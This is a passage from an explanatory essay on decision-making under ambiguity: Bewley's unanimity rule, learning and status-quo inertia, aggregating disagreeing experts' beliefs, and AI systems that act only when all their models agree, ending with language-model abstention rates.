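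The world may also keep changing. Epstein and Schneider imagine a series of urns, each with five balls. The toss of a fair coin decides whether one ball is black or white, and that ball has the same color in every urn. A different administrator fills each urn with the other four balls, at least one of each color. The agent can learn the color of the fixed ball from past draws, but nothing about how the next administrator will choose the other four.

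If 60% of a long series of draws are black, the agent becomes sure that the fixed ball is black. The next urn then contains two to four black balls, so the chance of drawing black is between 0.4 and 0.8. Further draws will not narrow this range. An agent that kept drawing from a single urn would have settled on 0.6.

The early draws can even increase the ambiguity. The agent starts with a probability of exactly one half that the fixed ball is black. If α is 0.1 and three of the first five draws are black, that probability then ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, because the agent doesn't know how much the other balls contributed.

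Epstein and Schneider's agent uses maxmin, but Bewley's rule gives the same result when the alternative is a known chance of one half and the agent already has it. A doctor who thinks of each year's infections as a new urn will never give up a treatment known to work 50% of the time for one that has worked 60% of the time. This caution makes sense if the infection does change unpredictably. If it doesn't, her assumption keeps her from learning from her own data. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes as given what the agent can and cannot learn.

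Laboratory evidence also suggests that ambiguity can persist. In a 2015 experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, people's violations of one of Savage's axioms did not fade. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* responds to this experiment with a model in which the agent updates only priors that pass a plausibility test, and ambiguity need not disappear.

### An option that nobody tries

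So far the data have arrived whatever the agent chose. But a doctor who learns only from her own patients has to use the new treatment to find out about it. With Walley's priors and no trials, her probability that the new treatment works ranges from 0 to 1, so she gives the first patient the old one. This teaches her nothing about the new treatment, so the same reasoning applies to every later patient. If the new treatment works 60% of the time and s is 2, fifteen trials would probably be enough to persuade her, but she never runs the first. She keeps the status quo for lack of evidence, unlike Wang and Gilboa's decision maker, who keeps it because the evidence favors it.

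A doctor with a single prior can get stuck too, if she expects the new treatment to be slightly worse and thinks about one patient at a time. The standard remedy is to count the value of what she will learn, and it can also work for Bewley's agent. Suppose the new treatment succeeds either 30% or 70% of the time, and her probability for the higher figure ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose also that treating 20 patients will show which figure is right. Under her most pessimistic prior, she expects the trial to cost 0.1 recoveries per patient, or 2 in all. There is a one-quarter chance that it will reveal a treatment that adds 0.2 recoveries for each of N later patients. The plan's worst-case gain is

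0.25 × 0.2 × N − 2 = 0.05N − 2,

so she accepts the trial if more than 40 patients will come later.

This remedy depends heavily on her most pessimistic prior. If her lowest probability for the higher figure were 0.01, she would need more than 1,960 later patients. If it were zero, no number would be enough. Under Walley's priors, which seemed the most open-minded, she also refuses any trial and so cannot learn. For any number of later patients, some prior in the set gives failure such a high probability that the expected benefit does not cover the cost.

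### Trying an innovation on some people

Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, argues that a planner choosing between a status quo and an innovation should consider giving the innovation to some people and the old policy to the rest. To decide how many people get the innovation, Manski uses minimax regret, which makes the largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is the difference between the best result the planner could have achieved and the actual one.

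Suppose the new treatment's success rate is somewhere between L and U, with L below 0.5 and U above it, and a fraction x of patients receive it. If the true rate is U, the regret is (1−x)(U−0.5), because too few patients got the new treatment. If it is L, the regret is x(0.5−L), because too many did. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

x = (U − 0.5) / (U − L).

With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, one third of the patients get the new treatment. The fraction is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever it is unclear which treatment is better. Manski makes exceptions for large fixed costs and for moral considerations that don't depend on consequences, such as an objection to treating similar patients differently.

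In the adaptive version, the planner recalculates the fraction for each new group as results come in. Suppose patients arrive in groups of 30 and the planner uses Walley's range with s = 2. The first range is 0 to 1, so 15 patients get the new treatment. If 9 of them recover, the range becomes 0.53 to 0.65, and everyone in the second group gets it. The planner has then moved away from the status quo without having to judge that the trial was worth running.

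A Bewley agent whose status quo is to give everyone the old treatment would not accept this plan for Manski's reasons. Moving a fraction x of patients to the new treatment changes the expected recovery rate by x(r − 0.5), where r is the new treatment's expected success rate. A smaller x shrinks the change but keeps its sign, so if moving everyone raises expected recovery under some priors and lowers it under others, moving any smaller fraction does too. Manski's planner would split even the last group it treated, only to limit regret. Bewley's agent runs a trial only when, under every prior, the later benefits outweigh the trial's downsides.

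Changing the default would avoid this problem. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski (2013) observes that institutions for collective decisions often privilege the status quo, which can stop a society from learning the merits of innovations. He examines how far adaptive diversification can still work when people vote or negotiate. Suppose a health service made it the default to give each unproven treatment to half of the eligible patients. The inertia that would otherwise have kept a doctor from starting this trial when she could not rank the treatments would now lead her to continue it. She would stop only when all her priors favored one treatment.

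## Deciding for a group whose members or experts disagree

The doctor in the last section considered a range of success rates. A health minister can face the same problem when advisers each give a single estimate but disagree with one another. Suppose the existing treatment works for 50% of patients, and the advisers' estimates for a new one run from 30% to 60%. If the minister has no reason to trust one adviser more than another, the advisers' estimates can serve as the set of priors.

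### A veto for every expert

For a group, Bewley's theory becomes the rule that a policy f should replace the status quo s only if

EU_i(f) > EU_i(s) for every expert i,

where EU_i is expected utility under expert i's prior. Every expert therefore has a veto. The minister keeps the existing treatment, because at least one adviser expects the new one to cure fewer people.

These advisers disagree only about facts, since they all want as many recoveries as possible. Members of a group often want different things as well. When the chances are known, the standard approach in economics relies on a result John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group and its members all maximize expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group must maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The requirement to respect unanimous preferences, called the Pareto principle,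 causes trouble when members disagree about both facts and values, even though it sounds hard to object to.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two exchanges. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so she trades her banana for his apple. In the second, two investors bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third. The same equations describe both exchanges, and everyone prefers to trade. But the investors cannot both be right about oil, whereas Alice and Bob simply have different tastes.

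Gilboa and colleagues distinguish probabilities from utilities because people sensibly ask experts what probabilities to use, but not what to like. They accept that one could coherently treat both as only parts of a mathematical description of people's choices, in which case neither can be mistaken.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe a bet that destroys a pillow. Joe thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow contains natural down, and Bob thinks the chance is 10%. The loser will pay the winner $100. To settle the bet, they have to cut the pillow open, and the winner will replace it for $50. Joe and Bob each expect to gain 0.9 × (100 − 50) − 0.1 × 100 = $35.

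Suppose both used the same probability p for natural down. Joe's expected gain would be 150p − 100 and Bob's would be 50 − 150p, which add up to −50 for any p. Joe gains only if p is above two thirds and Bob only if it is below one third, so they both welcome the bet only because their beliefs conflict.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but not their reasons for it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to act on it. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and cannot adopt both Joe's and Bob's. The argument does not depend on anyone being irrational, since each may be able to defend his belief.

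### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle but add a condition. A person is involved in replacing g with f if, in at least one state, that person is not indifferent between what f and g give. Then f no-betting dominates g if someone is involved and both of these conditions hold:

- Every involved person strictly prefers f to g under their own prior.
- There is a single prior under which every involved person would have higher expected utility from f than from g. Nobody has to hold this prior.

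The pillow bet fails the second condition, but people with different beliefs can still share risks. Suppose Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk her own $1 million. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30% puts up the money in return for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so the deal is worthwhile for him at any probability of success above about 18%. It is worthwhile for Agnes at any probability above zero.

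A regulator can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes, but the shared prior can be one that everybody rejects. Suppose Abigail and Bart can each invest 2 in a venture. It pays her 3 and him nothing in state 1, her nothing and him 3 in state 2, and each of them 4 in state 3. She is certain of state 1 and he is certain of state 2. The venture passes the test because both would expect to gain if the three states were equally likely. Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that at least one of the two is wrong, so both may be wrong to rule out state 3. They concede that a bet could pass if someone added a far-fetched state in which it brought everyone eternal bliss. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the criterion may also be too narrow for people who do not have a single prior.

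Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) show in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that a series of no-betting improvements can add up to a change that no shared prior would justify. They examine a stricter test, unanimity Pareto dominance, which requires everyone involved to gain under every member's prior. This test applies Bewley's rule to each person's interests, using the whole group's beliefs as the set of priors. It is transitive, but applying it requires knowing what people believe.

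The two tests give different results for Ada, another entrepreneur, who would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Suppose this costs her the equivalent of $1.5 million, and that the other terms and beliefs are the same as for Agnes. Ada expects to gain 0.9 × 4.5 − 1.5 = $2.55 million. Her investor is glad to fund her, but under his prior she has an expected loss of $0.15 million. The deal passes the no-betting test because both gain under Ada's prior, but it fails the stricter test because Ada loses under the investor's.

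Brunnermeier and colleagues depart further from the Pareto principle by ignoring what people prefer under their own beliefs. Their planner treats every weighted average of the members' priors as reasonable and measures welfare as a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For given utility weights, x is belief-neutral superior to y if x's expected welfare is at least as high as y's under every reasonable prior and higher under at least one. With equal weights, not betting on the pillow is superior, because the bet costs Joe and Bob $50 between them whatever the pillow contains.

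A second version of their criterion does not require the planner to choose weights. An allocation is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable prior, some feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from prior to prior. Under Joe's prior, for example, both men would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. An allocation is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any reasonable prior.

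The table applies the criteria to both cases, treating Ada and her investor as risk neutral.

| Criterion | Pillow bet or no bet | Ada's company or no company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto principle | bet | company |
| No-betting | no ranking | company |
| Unanimity Pareto | no ranking | no ranking |
| Belief-neutral, equal weights | no bet | company |

Ada's company passes the belief-neutral criterion because the two partners' total expected gain is $0.5 million even under the investor's prior. The same criterion ranks the pillow bet as worse than not betting, whereas the no-betting criterion only fails to rank it as an improvement. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify overruling both men by assuming that the planner knows somebody's beliefs are distorted and that the two are not betting for fun. Gilboa and colleagues need neither assumption.

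### Giving society a set of priors

Joe and Bob each have a single prior. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, allow individuals to have sets of priors, and give both the individuals and society Bewley preferences. Person i has a utility function u_i and a set of priors P_i, while society has u₀ and P₀. They assume that, for every person, there are two outcomes that only this person cares about. Society then weakly prefers f to g whenever every individual does if and only if

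u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, and P₀ lies inside P_i for every person i with θ_i > 0.

The weights θ_i are nonnegative and not all zero, and γ is a constant. Utilities combine as in Harsanyi's theorem, but society may use only priors that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible.

For example, suppose the French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. A European Commission that gives weight to both may use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. To see why, suppose it also used 55% and faced a choice, affecting only France, between a sure 52 and a payment of 100 if the warming occurs. France prefers the sure 52, because the payment is worth at most 50 to it, and Britain is indifferent. The Commission should therefore weakly prefer the sure 52 too, but it cannot, because the payment is worth 55 at a probability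 of 55%.

The Commission ends up with a narrower range than either government. If Britain were certain that the probability was exactly 45%, the Commission would have to be certain of it too. The people with the most precise beliefs therefore have the most influence, whether or not they have better evidence.

If the French range ran only from 10% to 30%, the two governments would have no prior in common, and the Commission would have to give one of them no weight at all. If everyone has a single prior and no two people agree, society must adopt only one person's preferences. Hylland and Zeckhauser found this kind of impossibility for complete preferences in 1979, and Mongin developed it in the 1990s. Incomplete preferences make the problem less severe, because people's sets of priors can overlap where single priors would differ.

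Maxmin preferences do not help, even when everyone has the same set of priors. Suppose Ann and Ben both have priors from 0.3 to 0.6 for H, and society values the sum of their utilities. One policy gives Ann the ticket on H and Ben the ticket on not-H. The other gives her 31 in cash and him 41. If both use maxmin, they value their tickets at 30 and 40, so each prefers the cash. But the tickets always pay 100 in total and the cash only 72, so a maxmin planner chooses the tickets, against both their preferences. This conflict does not arise with Bewley preferences, because neither Ann nor Ben can rank the ticket against the cash.

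Danan and colleagues also offer a principle that never requires society to exclude anyone. Under it, society has to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone has the same tastes over the possible outcomes and their mixtures. If everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of outcomes in the same order, P₀ may contain any weighted averages of individuals' priors. The Commission can use probabilities from 10% to 60%, even if the French range stops at 30%.

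As Mudekereza (2025) also notes in *Robust Social Planning*, the belief-neutral welfare criterion is a special case. It applies when each individual has a single prior and society uses every weighted average of those priors. But the principle also allows the Commission to settle on a single figure, such as 45%. It therefore permits, but does not require, a rule that gives every expert a veto.

### When the most plausible beliefs differ

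Overlapping ranges may not be enough if people find some priors more plausible than others. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* uses Faro's variational preferences, with c_i(p) as person i's tolerance for expected losses under the prior p, which is zero for the priors that i finds most plausible. If the planner respects unanimous preferences, its own tolerance c₀ must satisfy

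c₀(p) ≥ α_i c_i(p) for every person i and every prior p,

where α_i is the person's weight. The reason is again a choice that affects only one person. Since everyone else is indifferent, the planner has to accept any loss that this person accepts. Yet the planner must have zero tolerance under at least one prior, or it would accept a small loss that was certain. Everyone with a positive weight must also have zero tolerance under that prior, so they must all count it among the most plausible.

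Suppose France finds 42% most plausible and Britain 45%. Each tolerates a loss of 1 for every percentage point between a prior and the one it favors, and each has a weight of one half. The Commission's tolerance is smallest at 43.5%, where it must still be at least 0.75. The Commission would therefore accept a sure loss of 0.75. The theory rules this out, so the Commission has to ignore one government even though the two differ by only three points.

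In the choices behind the proof, only one person has anything at stake, so this is not another case of spurious unanimity, where people agree for conflicting reasons. The paper shows that the result needs only an axiom called Liberalism, which requires the planner to respect each person's preferences about matters that concern nobody else, such as the color of their own shirt. The common-taste principle avoids the impossibility by not covering such choices, so it lets the Commission overrule France even on matters that affect only France.

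### Disagreeing about future information

People can share a prior and still disagree because they expect to learn different things. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Preferences with Multiple Forecasts*, consider a government that offers job seekers a menu of jobs. Alice expects to learn which skills are in demand before she chooses, and Bob does not.

Suppose a nursing job is worth 100 if nurses are in demand and 0 if programmers are, and the reverse is true of a programming job. Alice and Bob both think the two cases are equally likely. A menu with these two jobs is worth 100 to Alice, who expects to pick the right one, but only 50 to Bob, who expects to have to guess. A steady job is worth 60 to each of them.

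Under the group version of Bewley's rule, one menu is at least as good as another if it has at least as high an expected value under every member's forecast. The value of a menu F under a forecast π is

Σ_p π(p) · max over f in F of EU_p(f),

where π(p) is the chance that the member will hold the belief p when the time comes to choose. The rule cannot rank the two-job menu against the steady job. If the government adds the steady job to the menu, however, the new menu is worth 100 to Alice and 60 to Bob, so it is at least as good as the steady job alone under both forecasts. A government can settle some disagreements in this way, but not when one policy has to apply to everyone.

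### A single dissenter

Suppose 99 experts expect a new treatment to cure 60% of patients, and one expects it to cure 45%. The old treatment cures 50%. A minister who switches only if every expert favors the new treatment will keep the old one, although the experts' average estimate for the new one is almost 60%. Consulting more experts makes this problem worse. If each expert has an independent 5% chance of opposing a reform, a panel of 10 will block it about 40% of the time and a panel of 50 about 92% of the time.

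The group could drop the status quo and use maxmin when experts disagree, as the government does in the lockdown example. But it may regret its decision once news arrives. To prevent this, Bastianello and colleagues add hypothetical experts until the panel's set of priors is rectangular, which is required for maxmin choices to be consistent over time. The added experts also make unanimity harder to reach. Bastianello and colleagues defend consulting many experts by arguing that there seems to be no objective way to choose the best one.

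A more promising reply is to limit which beliefs enter the set. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the planner exclude beliefs it knows to be wrong, even if some people hold them. They also exclude beliefs that contradict statistics everyone accepts. For example, all motorists may know the average accident rate while each believes their own risk is below average. If beliefs must fit the agreed rate, a planner can evaluate a seat-belt law without deciding which motorists are too optimistic. A group could also drop experts whose past forecasts fit the data much worse than the best forecaster's.

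Any such limit gives power to whoever decides which experts to admit. An official can keep the status quo by finding one credible dissenter, so anyone who wants reform has to discredit every dissenter. The limits are therefore easier to defend if the group adopts them before anyone knows which policy they will favor.

Another option is to weaken the veto. Nakamura and Yanagita axiomatize a hierarchical rule that, like the generalized Bewley preferences described earlier, needs the unanimous support of only one subgroup. If any 95 of the 100 experts are enough, the lone dissenter cannot block the treatment. Two such subgroups always share at least 90 members, so they cannot strictly support opposite changes. The group's preferences may still form a cycle, but only among 20 or more policies, because each step has at most five opponents and each of the 100 experts must oppose at least one step.

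A veto also does less damage if the group votes on several reforms together. In the earlier example of the two bets on H, each committee member vetoes one, but both accept the pair. Their agreement is not spurious, because the pair is better for the same reason under both priors.

### A default that nobody chose

These replies make vetoes rarer, but whenever the experts still disagree, the existing policy stays in place, even if nobody voted for it. Two countries with the same experts and the same values could keep opposite policies indefinitely, just because they started with them.

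It may not be clear which option is the default. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the pillow story so that Bob is 90% sure the pillow is poisonous, while Joe thinks there is only a 10% chance. Removing a poisonous pillow benefits society by $100, and there is no need to replace it. If q is the probability of poison, the bet has a total expected value of 100q − 50(1 − q), which is $85 under Bob's prior and −$35 under Joe's. The criterion cannot rank the bet against no bet, and Brunnermeier and colleagues tell the planner not to intervene in such cases, so Joe and Bob cut the pillow open. If the planner had taken the intact pillow as the status quo, the same disagreement would have been a reason to stop them.

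The no-betting criterion also depends on the starting point. Two risk-averse people who are fully insured cannot make a no-betting improvement by trading on their different beliefs. But if they have already traded as far as they both want to, undoing the trade is not a no-betting improvement either, because they would not both prefer it.

A group can answer part of this objection by choosing its defaults openly. Members who disagree about a policy may still agree that it should expire after five years or, similar to Manski's proposal, that half of the eligible patients should receive an unproven treatment. But if they cannot agree on a default either, some earlier default will have to apply.

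The group can also do without a default. Danan and colleagues show that if society completes its preferences in a way that is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition, the result must rank each policy f by

α(f) · (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) · (highest expected utility of f),

where α(f), a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of caution. A minister who applies the same degree of caution to every policy would value the new treatment at 0.6 − 0.3α and the old one at 0.5, and so would switch if α were below one third. The choice would no longer depend on which treatment was already in use, but the minister would have to justify the value of α.

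## Artificial agents that act only when every model agrees

A minister who wants to follow the unanimity rule has to find experts. A computer program can keep its own set of models instead, each of which gives the probabilities of what would follow from any action. The rule then becomes a procedure:

1. Start with a set of models and discard those that do not fit the data.
2. Under each remaining model, work out the expected value of every available action and of the default.
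3. If an action has a higher expected value than the default under every model, take it.
4. Otherwise, keep the default or ask a person.

Suppose a program controls a factory's battery and by default follows the operator's charging schedule. It has three models of electricity prices. Saving some charge for the evening would gain €60 under the first model and €20 under the second, but lose €10 under the third, so the program follows the schedule. If a week of new prices rules out the third model, the program saves the charge.

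Each model serves as a prior, so this is Bewley's rule with inertia. Engineers usually add the assumption that one of the models is true. This guarantees that an action has a higher expected value than the default whenever every model ranks it higher, because the true model is one of them. Bewley's theory offers no such guarantee, because a set of priors only describes what an agent believes. Computer scientists have designed several programs of this kind, which differ mainly in how they try to keep the true model in the set and in what they do when the models disagree.

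### Answering only when the data settle the question

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built a program that either translates an English question into a database query or answers "don't know". Their motivating example is a person who asks a computer how many painkillers to take, for whom a wrong answer is worse than none.

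The program learns from questions paired with database terms, but nobody tells it which word produces which term. Suppose it has three examples:

- "cities in Iowa" gives the terms *city* and *IA*
- "cities in Ohio" gives *city* and *OH*
- "area of Iowa" gives *area* and *IA*

The term *city* could come from "cities" or "in", and the term *area* could come from "area" or "of", so four dictionaries fit the examples. All four translate "area of Ohio" as *area* and *OH*, so the program gives that answer although the question is not among the examples. For "area in Ohio", two of the dictionaries add the term *city*, so the program answers "don't know".

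If the true dictionary is among those the program considers, every answer the program gives is correct, even if an adversary picks the questions. No other method with this guarantee could answer more questions, because any question the program declines has at least two answers that fit the data.

Infinitely many dictionaries can fit, but Khani and colleagues prove that the program only has to check two. The program allows a word to produce fractional amounts of a term, which makes the set of dictionaries convex. It then picks one dictionary from the interior of the set and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If any two dictionaries in the set disagree about a question, the chance that the two it picked agree on it is zero. Allowing fractions adds dictionaries to the set, so the program may decline more questions, but its answers are still correct.

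Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about American geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Since "largest" means something different for rivers and cities, they used pairs of neighboring words instead of single words. The program recovered the right terms for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, with no errors. The best existing system answered 91.1% correctly but could not identify which of its answers were wrong. Khani and colleagues suggest passing the questions the program leaves unanswered to a person.

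This is Bewley's rule with silence as the status quo. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c, and silence is worth 0. Under any one dictionary, an answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong, so it beats silence under all of them only if they all give that answer. An agent with a single prior would answer whenever its probability of being right was above c/(1 + c), which is 50% if c is 1 and 99% if c is 99. The unanimous program answers the same questions whatever c is, so its caution suits questions about painkillers, where a mistake can do serious harm, but is excessive for trivia.

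### Learning from "don't know"

Khani's program learns nothing from the questions it doesn't answer. Eight years earlier, in *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied learners that are given the right answer whenever they output "don't know". They required that such a learner, with high probability, never give a wrong answer, and they limited how many times it could output "don't know".

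In one example, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the first is there without the second, and the owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs. The owner makes a prediction if all the pairs not yet ruled out imply the same outcome, and otherwise says "don't know" and watches what happens. Each time, what the owner sees rules out at least one pair, so the owner says "don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who only memorized what happened with each group of customers might have to say it 1,024 times.

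An owner who always predicted what most of the remaining pairs implied would never say "don't know" and would be wrong at most six times, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining pairs. Li and colleagues show that for some problems, a learner that never guesses may have to say "don't know" exponentially more often than a learner that guesses makes mistakes. If an outcome occurs only when certain of 40 conditions all hold, the learner that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes, while the one that never guesses may have to say "don't know" on the order of a million times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners between these extremes, which may make a few mistakes to say "don't know" less often.

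Inertia can prevent learning, since a doctor who keeps giving the old treatment learns nothing about the new one. A program can avoid this by asking a person when its models disagree, because the answer rules out at least one model. But the person has to know the answer and be willing to keep answering.

Li and colleagues also use their learners to guide exploration, where they treat ignorance in the opposite way from Bewley. In another example, an agent travels repeatedly across a network and has learned that the middle route costs 13. It can work out that the bottom route costs more, but the top route includes a link whose cost it cannot determine. The agent provisionally assumes that this link is free, tries the top route and finds that it costs only 12. An agent with inertia that considered one trip at a time would have kept taking the middle route. Optimism works well here because the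 worst outcome is one trip on a costlier route.

### Improving on a policy already in use

Many organizations cannot experiment freely but have records of how their current methods have performed. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs to earn rewards over time, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) looked for a way to improve a policy without risking a worse one.

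Their method uses the record to estimate how each action changes the situation, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain in expected total reward over the current policy, across all models within these margins. Keeping the current policy has a gain of zero, so the chosen policy is never worse if the true model is within the margins. Petrik and colleagues took the idea from research on robust control and do not cite Bewley, but their method follows his rule closely, adding only a way to choose among improvements.

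They contrast it with the standard test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the old policy's best case. In one of their examples, the new policy is worth −9 under one model and 11 under the other, while the old one is worth −10 and 10. The new policy gains 1 under either model, but the standard test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. That test is essentially the twofold rule of Echenique and colleagues, which cannot rank the ticket on H against the same ticket plus 1.

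Petrik and colleagues also found that the best policy may need to choose between actions at random. In another example, one action gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second, while another gains nothing under the first and 1 under the second. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected gain of one half under either model. For the same reason, Bewley's agent gives up 45 for a coin toss between the two tickets.

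The main obstacle is computation. Finding the policy with the largest worst-case gain is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues therefore simplify the problem by assuming that the effects of the current policy are known exactly, since most of the data come from using it. The current policy then has the same value under every model, just as a sure amount does, so the problem reduces to maxmin and becomes easy to solve.

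In a simulation of customers using a website, the shortcut did much better than the other methods when data were scarce. Optimizing for the estimated model sometimes produced a policy significantly worse than the one in use. In a simulation of a battery that buys and sells electricity, the shortcut gave the best results in most cases.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

The margins of error are often too wide to be useful. Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves on each, making 100 combinations of square and move. By Petrik and colleagues' formula, getting every margin down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 2, with 95% confidence takes about 5,000 observations of each combination. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) reports that in all its experiments the largest margin would have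 been 2, which rules nothing out.

They also criticize the shortcut of assuming that the old policy's effects are known exactly. If the old policy takes each possible action some of the time, this amounts to assuming that the whole estimated model is correct.

Their own method counts observations. If the record contains too few cases of an action in some situation, the new policy takes that action as often as the old one did. It divides the remaining probability however looks best under the estimated model. For example, if the old policy goes left 50% of the time, right 30% and up 20%, and the record has too few cases of going left, the new policy still goes left 50% of the time and gives the other 50% to whichever of right and up has the higher estimated value.

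Laroche and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the new policy can be than the old one. The limit holds with high probability, and it shrinks as they require more observations before departing from the old policy. Requiring many observations can leave almost nothing to change, so the designer has to find a workable number by experiment. The researchers ran each test 100,000 times with randomly generated data, and their methods did better than existing ones on both average performance and safety, measured by the average of the worst 1% of runs. A variant that can make a rarely tried action less frequent, but never more frequent, was even safer in their experiments, though it has no guarantee.

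Like Bewley's agent, this method falls back on the status quo when uncertainty is high, and it can do so in one situation while improving on the status quo in another. But it measures uncertainty by counting observations rather than by checking whether the plausible models disagree. It copies the old policy on a rarely tried action even if that action is better under every plausible model. Where data are plentiful, it follows the best estimate even if the old policy is better under some plausible models.

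Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the sharp cutoff with a limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one. The limit is tighter where there are fewer data. This version takes more risks but still has a safety guarantee, much as Savochkin's agent tolerates limited losses. Sometimes nobody can write the old policy down, for example when the record shows what many different doctors did, so it has to be estimated. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers these cases.

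### Deferring to a mentor

The default can also be to defer to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that can hand control to a mentor at any step. The agent assigns probabilities to models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. It considers the most probable models, just enough of them to reach a chosen share of the total probability, and values each policy by its worst case among them. A larger share makes the agent more pessimistic.

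Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The designers do not have to define which events are bad, because a pessimistic agent still takes seriously some model in which the unprecedented event is a disaster. The agent is theoretical, and one can compute its actions only when the models are very simple.

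Cohen and Hutter's agent uses maxmin, so it can depart from precedent where Bewley's agent would not. Similarly, a maxmin owner of the ticket on H sells it for 40, while Bewley's agent keeps it. Cohen and Hutter's agent is conservative because it usually knows more about its mentor's actions than about new ones. If the familiar method were more uncertain than the new one, pessimism would be a reason to abandon it.

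### A guardrail that checks for harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) describes a guardrail, separate from the agent, that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability could be too high. The guardrail assigns a probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

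The data might cause the guardrail to rule out the true theory, but Bengio and colleagues show that this is unlikely. For any δ above zero, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. If the true theory starts at 10% and δ is 5%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability stays at or above 0.5%. In that case, a guardrail that checks every theory with a probability of at least 0.5% always includes the true one, so the highest probability of harm among these theories is an upper limit on the true probability of harm. The guardrail never has to check more than 200 theories at once.

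The designers do not know which theory is true, so they do not know its prior probability. If they assume a lower prior to be safe, the guardrail has to consider more theories and will block more actions.

Any theory on the list can block an action, as any prior can under Bewley's rule. But the guardrail compares the probability of harm with a fixed limit, whereas Bewley's agent compares the action with the default. Suppose closing a valve has a 1% to 4% chance of causing harm, depending on the theory, and the chance is one percentage point higher under every theory if the valve is left open. A guardrail with a limit of 3% stops the agent from closing the valve. Bewley's agent would close it, assuming nothing else is at stake. A fixed limit makes sense only if blocking an action is reasonably safe.

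### How often language models guess

A language model does not keep an explicit list of hypotheses. A developer can approximate one by asking several models the same question and answering only if they all agree. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.8% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on even fewer. If the models learned the same falsehoods from similar data, they could agree on a wrong answer as often as 20% of the time. The guarantee of unanimous prediction requires at least one of the models to be right on every question.

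Another approach is to train a single model to recognize what it does not know. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) proposes doing this with reinforcement learning that needs very little data. It cites findings that even the best language models misjudged their own competence more than a fifth of the time.

Recent tests show large differences in how often leading models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

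wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

A model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, however much it knows. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Some models have since become much more willing to abstain. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no loss of accuracy.

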